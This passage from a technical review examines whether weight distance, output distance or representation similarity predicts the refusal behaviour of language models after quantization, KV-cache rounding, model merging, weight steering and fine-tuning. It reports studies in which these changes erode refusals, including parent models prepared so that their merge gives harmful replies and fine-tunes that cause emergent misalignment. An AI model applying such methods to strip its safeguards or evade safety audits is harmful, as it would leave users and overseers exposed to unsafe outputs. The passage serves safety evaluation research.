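The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. Labels from Kaya, the only human labeller, give a shift of 19.4 points (confidence interval 6 to 33) instead of 6.2. The two sources differ mostly on replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply, but both show a shift in the same direction.

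### Reversing, shuffling and rescaling the error

To test whether any weight change of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya built artificial errors from the real one. One copy of the model used the error with its sign reversed (W − E instead of W + E). Three copies shuffled the errors within each group of 64, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise. In all six, the error had the same length as the real one in every row of each matrix. Two more copies used the real error scaled by half and by two. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

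| Change to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks complied with | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
| Gaussian (three copies) | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Half size | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Double size | −17.8 | +10.7 |

The six copies with random weight changes averaged −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen, so random changes did not consistently shift either model in one direction. Scaling the real quantization error changed behaviour almost in proportion, by −7.2 points per unit of error in Llama and +4.6 in Qwen.

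A first-order approximation accounts for most of this. Let g be the slope of the compliance rate with respect to each weight. If someone adds a times the error E, the rate changes by approximately

a (g · E).

Reversing E reverses the sign of the change, and halving E halves it. For random errors, g · E averages zero, but it can be positive or negative for any single error. This is why one shuffled copy of Llama complied 7.3 points less often and one Gaussian copy complied 6.5 points more often.

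Compliance therefore appeared continuous along this line, judging from a handful of points. Under greedy decoding, each prompt's label changes abruptly, but the average over 400 prompts changed steadily. In Llama, the slope was about 0.8 points per 1% of weight change. Weight distance alone doesn't determine this slope, because shuffled errors of the same length had quite different effects.

This also qualifies the idea of a safety basin in which random noise is harmless. Three of Llama's six random copies shifted by amounts whose confidence intervals exclude zero, although these shifts were measured on jailbreak prompts rather than plain harmful requests.

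Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, and the reversal supports this. The evidence is weaker that rounding error differs from other changes of the same size. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where a shift had appeared, and choosing cases this way favours steep slopes. Many errors are possible, each with its own effect, and the real one may have happened to matter more than most.

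The shuffled copies of Llama averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, whereas the Gaussian copies averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps the exact set of errors in each group, so part of the effect may come from the errors' values rather than their arrangement, but three copies of each kind are too few to tell.

### Likelihood and the refusal direction

People often check a quantized model by measuring how much probability it gives to ordinary text. Kaya ran this check on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. At half size, Llama's quantization error lowered the log-probability of those replies by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too small a drop to detect this way, but the copy's jailbreak compliance rate was already 5.8 points lower.

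Larger losses of likelihood didn't mean larger shifts either. Llama's random copies lost 0.061 to 0.069 nats per token, more than the 0.038 lost by the real 4-bit copy. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.265 nats when converted to MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. That was nearly twice the loss from ordinary rounding, but the rate of harmful replies after a forced start fell by only 0.7 points.

Measuring the model's activations seemed more promising. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in them, so Kaya measured how far each copy moved along that direction just before it began to write. Moving towards refusal should have made a copy less compliant.

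The real error moved both models in the expected direction, and the reversed error moved them the other way. Other copies also moved, but their behaviour didn't change as expected. In Qwen, the 4-bit copy moved by −0.80, away from refusal. One Gaussian copy moved by −0.66 and the MXFP4 copy by −0.61, but neither gave significantly more harmful replies. On the jailbreak prompts, the ordinary 4-bit copy moved further, by −1.42, but its compliance rate didn't change significantly.

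Across Llama's 14 copies, the rank correlation between this movement and compliance was −0.54, which is only just significant. The double-size error made Llama refuse the most, but it moved Llama slightly away from refusal.

Kadadekar also had trouble using internal measures to tell which quantized models had become less safe. In every quantized model tested, including those that lost most of their refusals, the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was also true in models that remained safe.

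A score based on how refusals are worded did better. It measures changes in features such as the variety of their openings. It flagged all ten of Kadadekar's dangerous or nearly dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized ones. But Kadadekar chose the cut-off using the same 45 copies, and computing the score requires running the model on harmful prompts, so it saves little work over testing refusal directly.

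### Why audits disagree

Two 4-bit copies of the same model can have quantization errors that point in almost unrelated directions. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, use sample text to decide how to round weights so that the model's outputs change less. In Kaya's measurements, the cosine similarity with the errors from simple rounding was about 0.3 for GPTQ's errors and about 0.1 for MXFP4's. These errors probably don't all affect refusal in the same way.

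Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 percentage points after simple rounding and 5.2 points after GPTQ. AWQ and Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, caused no significant shift. Q4_K_M still changed 11.5% of Llama's labels, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In Qwen, AWQ produced almost the same shift as simple rounding.

Kadadekar also found Q4_K_M fairly mild, with refusal rates changing by at most 2.73 points in each of six models. But in the same audit, GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 20.9 points, whereas in Kaya's audit it raised the rate. The two audits used different prompts, different judges, and copies quantized with different software, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect.

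Changing only the prompts can change the measured effect of quantization. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B that became more harmful after a forced start complied with jailbreaks 2.3 points less often, which is not a significant change. Small samples can also give misleading results. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original, but on the next 400 the difference was 3.8 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

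Some audits measure the effects of fine-tuning as well as rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different group from those discussed earlier) report that all four methods they tested made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct less safe, but three of the four also fine-tune the model. With QLoRA, which combines 4-bit weights with LoRA training, Llama gave harmful replies to 42.3% of requests after training on ten harmless examples and 85.3% after training on ten harmful ones. The number of bits was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the training data.

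Their fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, it raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 29.8% to 37.1% at 4 bits and to 35.5% at 8 bits. Rounding error should be far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so it may not by itself explain why the two results are so close.

Keeping the weights most important to safety at 16 bits brought the 4-bit figure down to 30.6%. Errors in those weights may cause most of the safety loss. But the method's default setting protects 60% of the weights, which would also make the total error much smaller.

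The inputs that quantization affects most are more consistent across methods. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text and found that the sizes of their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Activations in the original model partly predicted which texts would have large errors. A developer may therefore be able to guess which prompts are vulnerable without knowing whether a particular quantized copy will refuse them more or less often.

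### When the weights stay the same

A model can also stop refusing some requests without any change to its weights. As it writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at every layer to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache can take up more memory than anything else in long conversations, so some systems save space by rounding the cache instead of the weights.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a 3-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B complied with 56.6% of the harmful HarmBench requests it had originally refused, while Gemma-2-9B complied with only 2.6%. The weight distance was zero in both cases, and the mean squared error in the cache, measured on a smaller set of prompts, was similar, at 0.32 and 0.37.

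The 3-bit cache seems to have damaged DeepSeek generally, beyond its loss of refusal. DeepSeek's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.9 to 62, while Gemma's rose only from 7.7 to 11.7. DeepSeek also refused 58% of safe requests in another test, up from 17%. Damage this general would have shown up in an ordinary quality check.

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a hidden failure. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused, although perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate barely moved, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because new refusals on other prompts added back 8.4 of the 9.6 points lost. Xu and colleagues call this a loss of alignment, but most of the changes in either direction offset each other, leaving a small net drop in refusals. The change could still matter if the newly answered requests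 are more dangerous than the newly refused ones.

They attribute the differences between models to where the cache stores information about refusal. Suppose one component of a key vector ranges over 14 units, another ranges over 1 unit, and both share the same 3-bit scale. The allowed values are then 2 units apart, so the narrower component loses nearly all its detail. If refusal depends on that component, quantization damages refusal far more than the average error suggests. Using a separate scale for every 64 components reduced DeepSeek's lost refusals on AdvBench from 51.6% to 7.6%.

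The number of bits doesn't reliably predict the effect on refusals either. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one 8-bit floating-point format in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, flipped 30.3% of refusals. Another flipped 7.1%, while evenly spaced 8-bit values flipped 0.2%.

A weight distance of zero therefore guarantees the same behaviour only if the two systems also do the same arithmetic. A distance between outputs would include the effect of the cache if the developer measures it on the system that users will run.

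## Merging and interpolating models

Averaging the weights of two related models in different proportions produces models along the line between them. These models test weight distance more cleanly than fine-tuning runs do, because the direction stays fixed while the distance varies. Some abilities change gradually along the line, but in one sweep, most of the change on a safety benchmark came in the last tenth of the line.

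### Ways to combine weights

To interpolate between two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, we mix each weight in one with the matching weight in the other:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ₁ + λ θ₂.

The mixing weight λ runs from 0 to 1. If a parameter is 2 in the first model and 6 in the second, it is 3 at λ = 0.25. Weight averaging gives every model an equal share, so λ is 0.5 for two models.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines differences instead. Fine-tuning a base model θ₀ on some task gives new weights θₖ, and the task vector is τₖ = θₖ − θ₀. A developer can add several of these to the base model in chosen amounts:

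θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

If the amounts add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. Developers use this to combine skills without further training, and to add the effects of safety training to models that specialise in medicine or finance.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging the weights of unrelated models usually fails because their hidden units are in different orders. For example, if we average the earlier network, 5 · max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x), with its reordered copy, each hidden unit gets an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every x.

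Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor mostly avoid this problem, since each hidden unit keeps roughly the role it had in the ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls shared ancestry the most important condition for successful merging. Such models tend to show linear mode connectivity, which means the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The usual measure is the loss barrier, the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two endpoint losses. If the endpoint losses are 2.0 and 2.1 and the loss peaks at 2.15, the barrier is 0.05.

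Song and Zheng also give a bound that explains why closeness helps. Suppose the slope of the loss can change by at most C per unit of distance, and the two models are d apart. Let f be the loss at the midpoint and g its slope there in the direction of the first model. Each end is d/2 away, so the losses at the two ends are at least

f + g · d/2 − C(d/2)²/2 and f − g · d/2 − C(d/2)²/2.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart, and the curvature of the loss along the line between them is at most C in magnitude. We can expand the loss around the midpoint to estimate it at each end. The slope terms cancel when we average the two expansions, so the midpoint's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most Cd²/8. Halving the distance between the models cuts this limit to a quarter.

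The same argument works for any smooth score, including refusal under sampling. But nobody knows C for refusal, and it must be very large if refusal drops suddenly. Low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee refusal either.

### What the line adds as a test

Fine-tuning runs differ in both direction and distance, so it is hard to tell which changed a model's behaviour. On a line between two models, the direction is fixed and the distance from the first model is λ times the full distance. If the score doesn't follow distance even here, a distance limit is unlikely to work across many directions.

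The two ends of the line also give a minimum for the sensitivity. Suppose refusal falls by 90 points between two models that are 0.071 apart, the distance Chen and colleagues measured for their harmful fine-tune. Somewhere on the line, refusal must fall at a rate of at least 90/0.071, or about 1,270 points per unit of distance. Under sampling, every refusal rate between those of the two ends must also occur somewhere on the line. As in the earlier example of a plateau and a drop, the location can't be inferred from the ends alone, so one has to test mixtures in between.

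### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested nine mixtures between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, for both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main method was SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table gives scores on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark on which higher is safer, and for Gemma also on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

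| λ (share of the instruction-tuned model) | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | IFEval, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1 |

Instruction-following rose fairly steadily along the line from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, but the ToxiGen safety score jumped by 28 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen over the last tenth. Mixing 10% of the base model into instruction-tuned Gemma therefore lowered its instruction-following score by one point and removed about two-thirds of what instruction tuning had added to its ToxiGen score.

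Part of the jump may come from the scoring. In the evaluation software that Hu and colleagues used, ToxiGen is normally a set of questions about whether a statement is hateful, and the model's answer is whichever of two options it gives the higher probability. As with greedy decoding, a change in the margin between the two options doesn't show until the margin crosses zero. Gemma's score was exactly 43.2 for the base model and the first three mixtures, which suggests that all four gave the same answer to nearly every question.

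The setup may also have differed between the mixtures and the released model. On all three benchmarks where Hu and colleagues measured calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy), it rose two to three times as much in Gemma's last step as in the step before. This could reflect a real bend in the curve or a difference in configuration files. Tests at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 would help distinguish the two.

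Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support this, since all nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. A bigger problem is that a mixture can follow instructions far better than the base model. Gemma at λ = 0.9 follows them almost as well as the released model, so it could be much more useful to someone with a harmful request.

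Moving back along the line between two models can also restore lost safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. The earlier model is the safe one here, whereas in Hu and colleagues' work it is the untrained end of the line.

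### Beyond the end of the line

Behaviour between two models poorly predicts behaviour beyond either of them. When Hu and colleagues extrapolated beyond the instruction-tuned model, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2, and accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

Adding several task vectors in amounts that sum to more than 1 doesn't necessarily carry the same risk. In *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026), some of the best Llama-3.1-8B merges combined up to eight task vectors in amounts that summed to between 2.5 and 3.75, with no single amount above 1. If eight task vectors are equally long and perpendicular, adding 0.4 of each gives a sum of 3.2, but the combined vector is only 1.13 times as long as one of them.

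### Predicting a mixture from a few tests

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether a few measurements can predict the scores of many mixtures. They took eight fine-tuned versions, or experts, of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, including one safety expert in each set. They measured every expert and every equal mixture of two, which makes 36 tests per set, and fitted a quadratic curve. Along the line between two experts, the predicted score is

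λ(2λ − 1) M₁ + (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ) M₂ + 4λ(1 − λ) M₁₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are the experts' scores, M₁₂ is the score of their equal mixture, and λ is the first expert's share.

The target was the average of five scores: instruction-following, maths, coding, translation, and refusal of harmful requests. On 150 new mixtures of all eight experts, the predictions were off by an average of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama. On the lines between pairs of experts, they were off by an average of 1.7 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama.

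This is good evidence that an overall score can vary smoothly between related models. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the predicted average is the average of five separate predictions, whose errors can cancel. For Gemma's maths scores, the predicted ranking of the mixtures was slightly worse than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.24.

A quadratic also can't fit a plateau followed by a sudden drop. If one expert refuses everything, the other refuses nothing, and their equal mixture refuses half, the formula gives a straight line, so it predicts 80% refusal when the safe expert's share is 80%. In the earlier example, where the margin runs from +40 to −40, the true refusal rate at that share is almost 100%.

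### Halfway between two models

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* that a model's position halfway between two others can be a poor guide to its behavior. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to rate how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two, weighting them equally, by four methods. These included TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves disagreements in sign before averaging, and DARE-TIES, which also discards some changes at random.

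| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

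The plain average is equally far from both parents in Euclidean distance, but it kept 92% of the difference between them in refusal and only 16% of the difference in rating accuracy. All the merged models rated harm less accurately than guessing would, probably because they often gave no rating.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the two weight changes. The changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal change was four to five times as long as the rating change in every layer. Averaging halves both, so the halved refusal change is still more than twice as long as the original rating change.

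The size of the weight changes is probably only part of the reason. Retraining the refusal model on about as many examples as the rating model made its large weight changes much rarer, but the plain average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and it refused fewer jailbreaks than before (58.8%). With the same parents and mixing weights, DARE-TIES rated 20.0% of prompts correctly and refused 29.2% of jailbreaks, so the merge method mattered a great deal. All these results come from one pair of tasks in a model with a billion weights, and the mixing weight was never varied.

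### Whether two safe models can make an unsafe one

Averaging the weights of two models that usually refuse can produce a model that rarely does. Suppose refusal depends on a single weight, u, through the margin 8u² − 4. Models with u = −1 and u = +1 both have a margin of +4 and refuse 98% of the time. Their average has u = 0 and a margin of −4, so it refuses 2% of the time.

Merging can produce a harmful language model if someone has prepared the parent models for it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful reply rates of up to 85.4% after merging in experiments with nine language models, although the manipulated models were safe before merging. Testing each parent model separately is therefore not enough when one comes from an untrusted source.

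The danger of merging ordinary models is mostly conjecture. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* suggests that interference between weight changes may weaken safety by accident, but its 85.4% figure comes from deliberate manipulation. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) gives some evidence the other way. It tested all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models, and they complied with almost none of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench. That is reassuring about obvious requests, but an average over all ten could hide one unsafe merge, and a model that refuses nearly everything would pass AdvBench easily.

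*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary, that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. One would expect this from interpolation, since the merged model includes part of the unsafe model's weight change. How much of that change a merge can tolerate depends on how safety changes with the mixing weight, so measuring it requires testing more than one weight.

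### Steering with weight differences

Contrastive weight steering, a technique from 2025, builds a line out of two opposite fine-tunes. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on replies that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another copy on replies that show its opposite. They then add some multiple k of the difference to a model from the same family:

θ(k) = θ + k (θ⁺ − θ⁻).

Both copies also learn things unrelated to the trait, such as the format of the training replies, and the subtraction cancels much of what they both learned. Wang and colleagues derived their danger direction from a single fine-tune, so it lacked this safeguard.

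The main alternative to weight steering is activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. On sycophancy questions unlike the training data, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. In another test, researchers trained a model never to refuse maths problems and then gave it harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Steering the weights towards refusal worked as intended, but activation steering based on the same refusal data didn't. However, mixing refusal examples into the training also generalised surprisingly well, and the comparison included only a few kinds of activation steering.

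They suggest that weight steering works because these weight differences are so small that the model responds to them almost linearly. If so, the change in behaviour should be roughly proportional to k, as it was for Kaya's scaled rounding errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues likewise report precise control over the intensity of a writing style from weight differences in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. But a near-linear response at small k doesn't show how large k can get before the response stops being near-linear.

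The direction can also be used for monitoring. Researchers compared the weight changes from several fine-tunes with an "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity distinguished data that caused emergent misalignment from control data, without requiring a prompt on which the model misbehaved. It is unclear how a developer should act on a single number that may be unreliable.

### When the training method changes the direction

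The same data can push a model in different directions depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the data that first produced emergent misalignment. They also found a "persona direction" by subtracting the model's average activations for aligned replies from its average activations for misaligned ones. The table gives the share of misaligned replies to questions unrelated to code, and the cosine similarity between the shift in the model's activations and the persona direction.

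| Training method | Misaligned replies | Similarity to persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Training all the weights shifted the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, but caused almost no broad misalignment. The exact misalignment rates are uncertain, since rank-32 LoRA gave 3.4% in another comparison, but the contrast between LoRA and full training held in four repeated runs.

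Weight distance didn't explain the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised distance from the original weights during full training, misaligned replies stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength. The penalty did remove the habit of writing insecure code.

Full training isn't safe in general, since full training on bad medical advice instead of insecure code produced about 22% misaligned replies. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA reuses an existing misaligned persona because it has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, while bad medical advice is close enough to broad misalignment to cause it under either method. This explanation needs more evidence, because they didn't test medical advice with LoRA and smaller Qwen models showed no such peak at rank 1.

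The "transplant" in the paper's title moved an activation direction between models, not a weight difference. The two models shared only their pretraining. With the direction added, 2.8% of replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The rate rose with the amount added, but large amounts made the replies incoherent, much as extrapolating past the end of a line ruined Gemma.

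Removing the direction can have opposite effects during and after training. In a finished model trained on bad medical advice, removing it cut misaligned replies from 21.4% to 9.8%. In a smaller model, steering away from it during training on the same kind of data raised them from 24.2% to 49.7%, while random directions had no such effect. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the steering by relying more heavily on the persona. A line through a finished model can show the effect of adding or subtracting a fixed change, but it can't show how further training would alter the model in response.

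### Using position to predict behaviour

A mixture's position on the line between two models with a common ancestor is a reasonable predictor of its alignment, once someone has tested several mixtures on that line. Some of these should be close to the aligned model, where Hu and colleagues found the largest change. The results don't carry over to another merge method or fine-tune.

Measuring margins instead of refusal rates would also help. A developer could use the margins of two or three mixtures near the aligned model to forecast where on the line refusals will start to disappear. Someone would still have to show that refusal margins in real models fall steadily enough for this to work.

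## Similarity of internal representations

Two models can refuse the same requests with very different margins, so a developer might look for the difference inside the network. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a vector of activations, and later layers compute the reply from these vectors. A model can stop refusing altogether while the usual scores for comparing representations stay close to perfect, so a high score doesn't guarantee anything about refusal. Measures that track one direction in activation space linked to refusal are more informative, but researchers have mostly used them to explain losses of safety after the fact.

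### Three ways to compare representations

To compare two models at a given layer, researchers run the same n prompts through both and record the activations, usually at the last token of each prompt. The first model's vectors become the rows of a matrix X and the second model's become the rows of Y. Researchers then centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average.

Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its linear version is

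CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. These two tables hold the dot products between every pair of prompts, so CKA measures whether both models arrange the prompts in the same shape. It runs from 0 to 1.

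Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the prompts' values correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of the pairs' correlations is 1 if some invertible linear map turns one representation into the other.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

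min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

Researchers often scale both matrices to length 1 first. Each measure ignores certain differences between the models:

| Measure | Same shift for every prompt | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects |
| Mean CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
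| Procrustes | ignores | ignores | ignores, if scaled first | detects |

It isn't obvious that a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks, applies such a map and changes the network's behaviour.

### Why a high score guarantees nothing

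Suppose a model's activations vary equally and independently along 100 directions, and someone deletes one of them. XᵀX then has 100 equal entries on its diagonal, while YᵀY and YᵀX have 99. If each entry is 1,

CKA = 99 / (√100 · √99) = √(99/100) ≈ 0.995.

Deleting a single direction from a model's internal representations may remove its ability to refuse, since Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the original and edited models would be just as high if the deleted direction affected only punctuation.

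CKA can be even less sensitive if the important direction has little variance. Deleting a direction with a tenth of the others' variance lowers CKA by only 0.00005. A similarity score closely related to the Procrustes distance falls by 0.0005, ten times as much. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that, in general, CKA depends on the square of the altered direction's variance, while the Procrustes-related score depends on the variance itself.

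Deleting a direction with a lot of variance can lower CKA sharply. In a synthetic example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting the largest direction, which held about 60% of the variance, cut CKA to 0.273. A direction's effect on CKA therefore depends on its variance, regardless of what the model uses it for.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this on real models in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They took ten versions of BERT, an early language model, and deleted up to 767 of the smallest directions from each representation. They then checked how accurately a simple classifier could predict a review's sentiment from what was left. A variant of CCA tracked the loss of accuracy best, Procrustes came second, and CKA was far behind. Across all their tests, Procrustes was the most consistent.

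All three measures miss some changes completely. Suppose refusal depends on the component of the last layer's vector along one direction, and someone reverses the sign of that component. A margin of +4 becomes −4, so refusal falls from 98% to 2%. But the change is a reflection, so CKA and mean CCA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

Subtracting the same vector from every representation also leaves the similarity score unchanged, because centring removes the shift. Yet this subtraction can lower every refusal margin, and it resembles the roughly constant shift that Blank and colleagues found in their cat-loving teacher model.

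A low score isn't reliable evidence of changed behaviour either. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers have altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while leaving the network's function almost unchanged.

For an altered copy, comparing the raw vectors gives a better guarantee, at least at the last layer. The copy starts with the original's coordinates, so there is little reason to rotate or centre the vectors first. If the alteration leaves the final matrix of token vectors unchanged, the margin between two tokens changes by at most the distance the representation moves times the distance between the two token vectors. If those distances are 0.5 and 2, the margin changes by at most 1.

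### From similar outputs to similar representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations, although identical outputs do. If a small divergence were enough, close outputs on tested prompts would be evidence that the models work alike, which might carry over to untested prompts.

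Let f(x) be a model's last representation of a text x, with M components, and let g(y) be the vector it stores for token y. The logit of y is f(x) · g(y). Comparing it with the logit of a reference token y₀ gives

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models have identical outputs, the left side is the same for both. Now choose M tokens and put their vectors, minus the reference token's, into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

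f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x).

The same matrix converts the second model's representation of every text into the first model's. This requires the representations and the token vectors to span all M dimensions, a condition that is easy to meet when a language model has tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions.

To show that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee similar representations, Nielsen and colleagues start with a model whose token vectors all have length ρ and in which each text's representation is closest in angle to one token's vector. They build a second model by shuffling the vectors among the tokens. Each text's representation moves with its closest token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's vector. The most probable token for each text is therefore the same in both models, but the other tokens are arranged differently around it.

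As ρ grows, both models give the favoured token nearly all the probability, so the KL between them approaches zero. The representations don't depend on ρ, and with a suitable shuffle no linear map connects them. In a simulation, the KL almost vanished while the representations stayed unrelated:

| Length of token vectors, ρ | KL, nats | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
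| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is because KL gives very little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9998, 0.00019 and 0.00001, and another swaps the last two. The KL is only 0.0005 nats, although the models' probabilities for each of the two unlikely tokens differ by a factor of 19.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between their representations was only 0.55. In one, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other between those of cars and horses. The example shows that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations. However, the KL between these two models was about 1.1 nats, so the example is weak evidence about models with a small KL.

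They then defined a stricter distance between outputs, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, it divides each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary across inputs, subtracts one model's values from the other's, and takes the standard deviation of the result. It does the same with inputs and labels exchanged, and keeps the largest value. (Two further terms, with a small weight, make it a metric.) If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most

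2Mε.

The bound is useful only when it is below 1. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had two dimensions, so ε had to be below 0.25, but their distance was about 1.55. In small synthetic tests, wider networks learned closer outputs and more similar representations, so larger models may come closer to meeting this requirement.

### Logit distance

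A simpler distance compares the logits directly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define it as

d = √(average over inputs x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²),

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' logits, shifted so that each set adds up to zero. They prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

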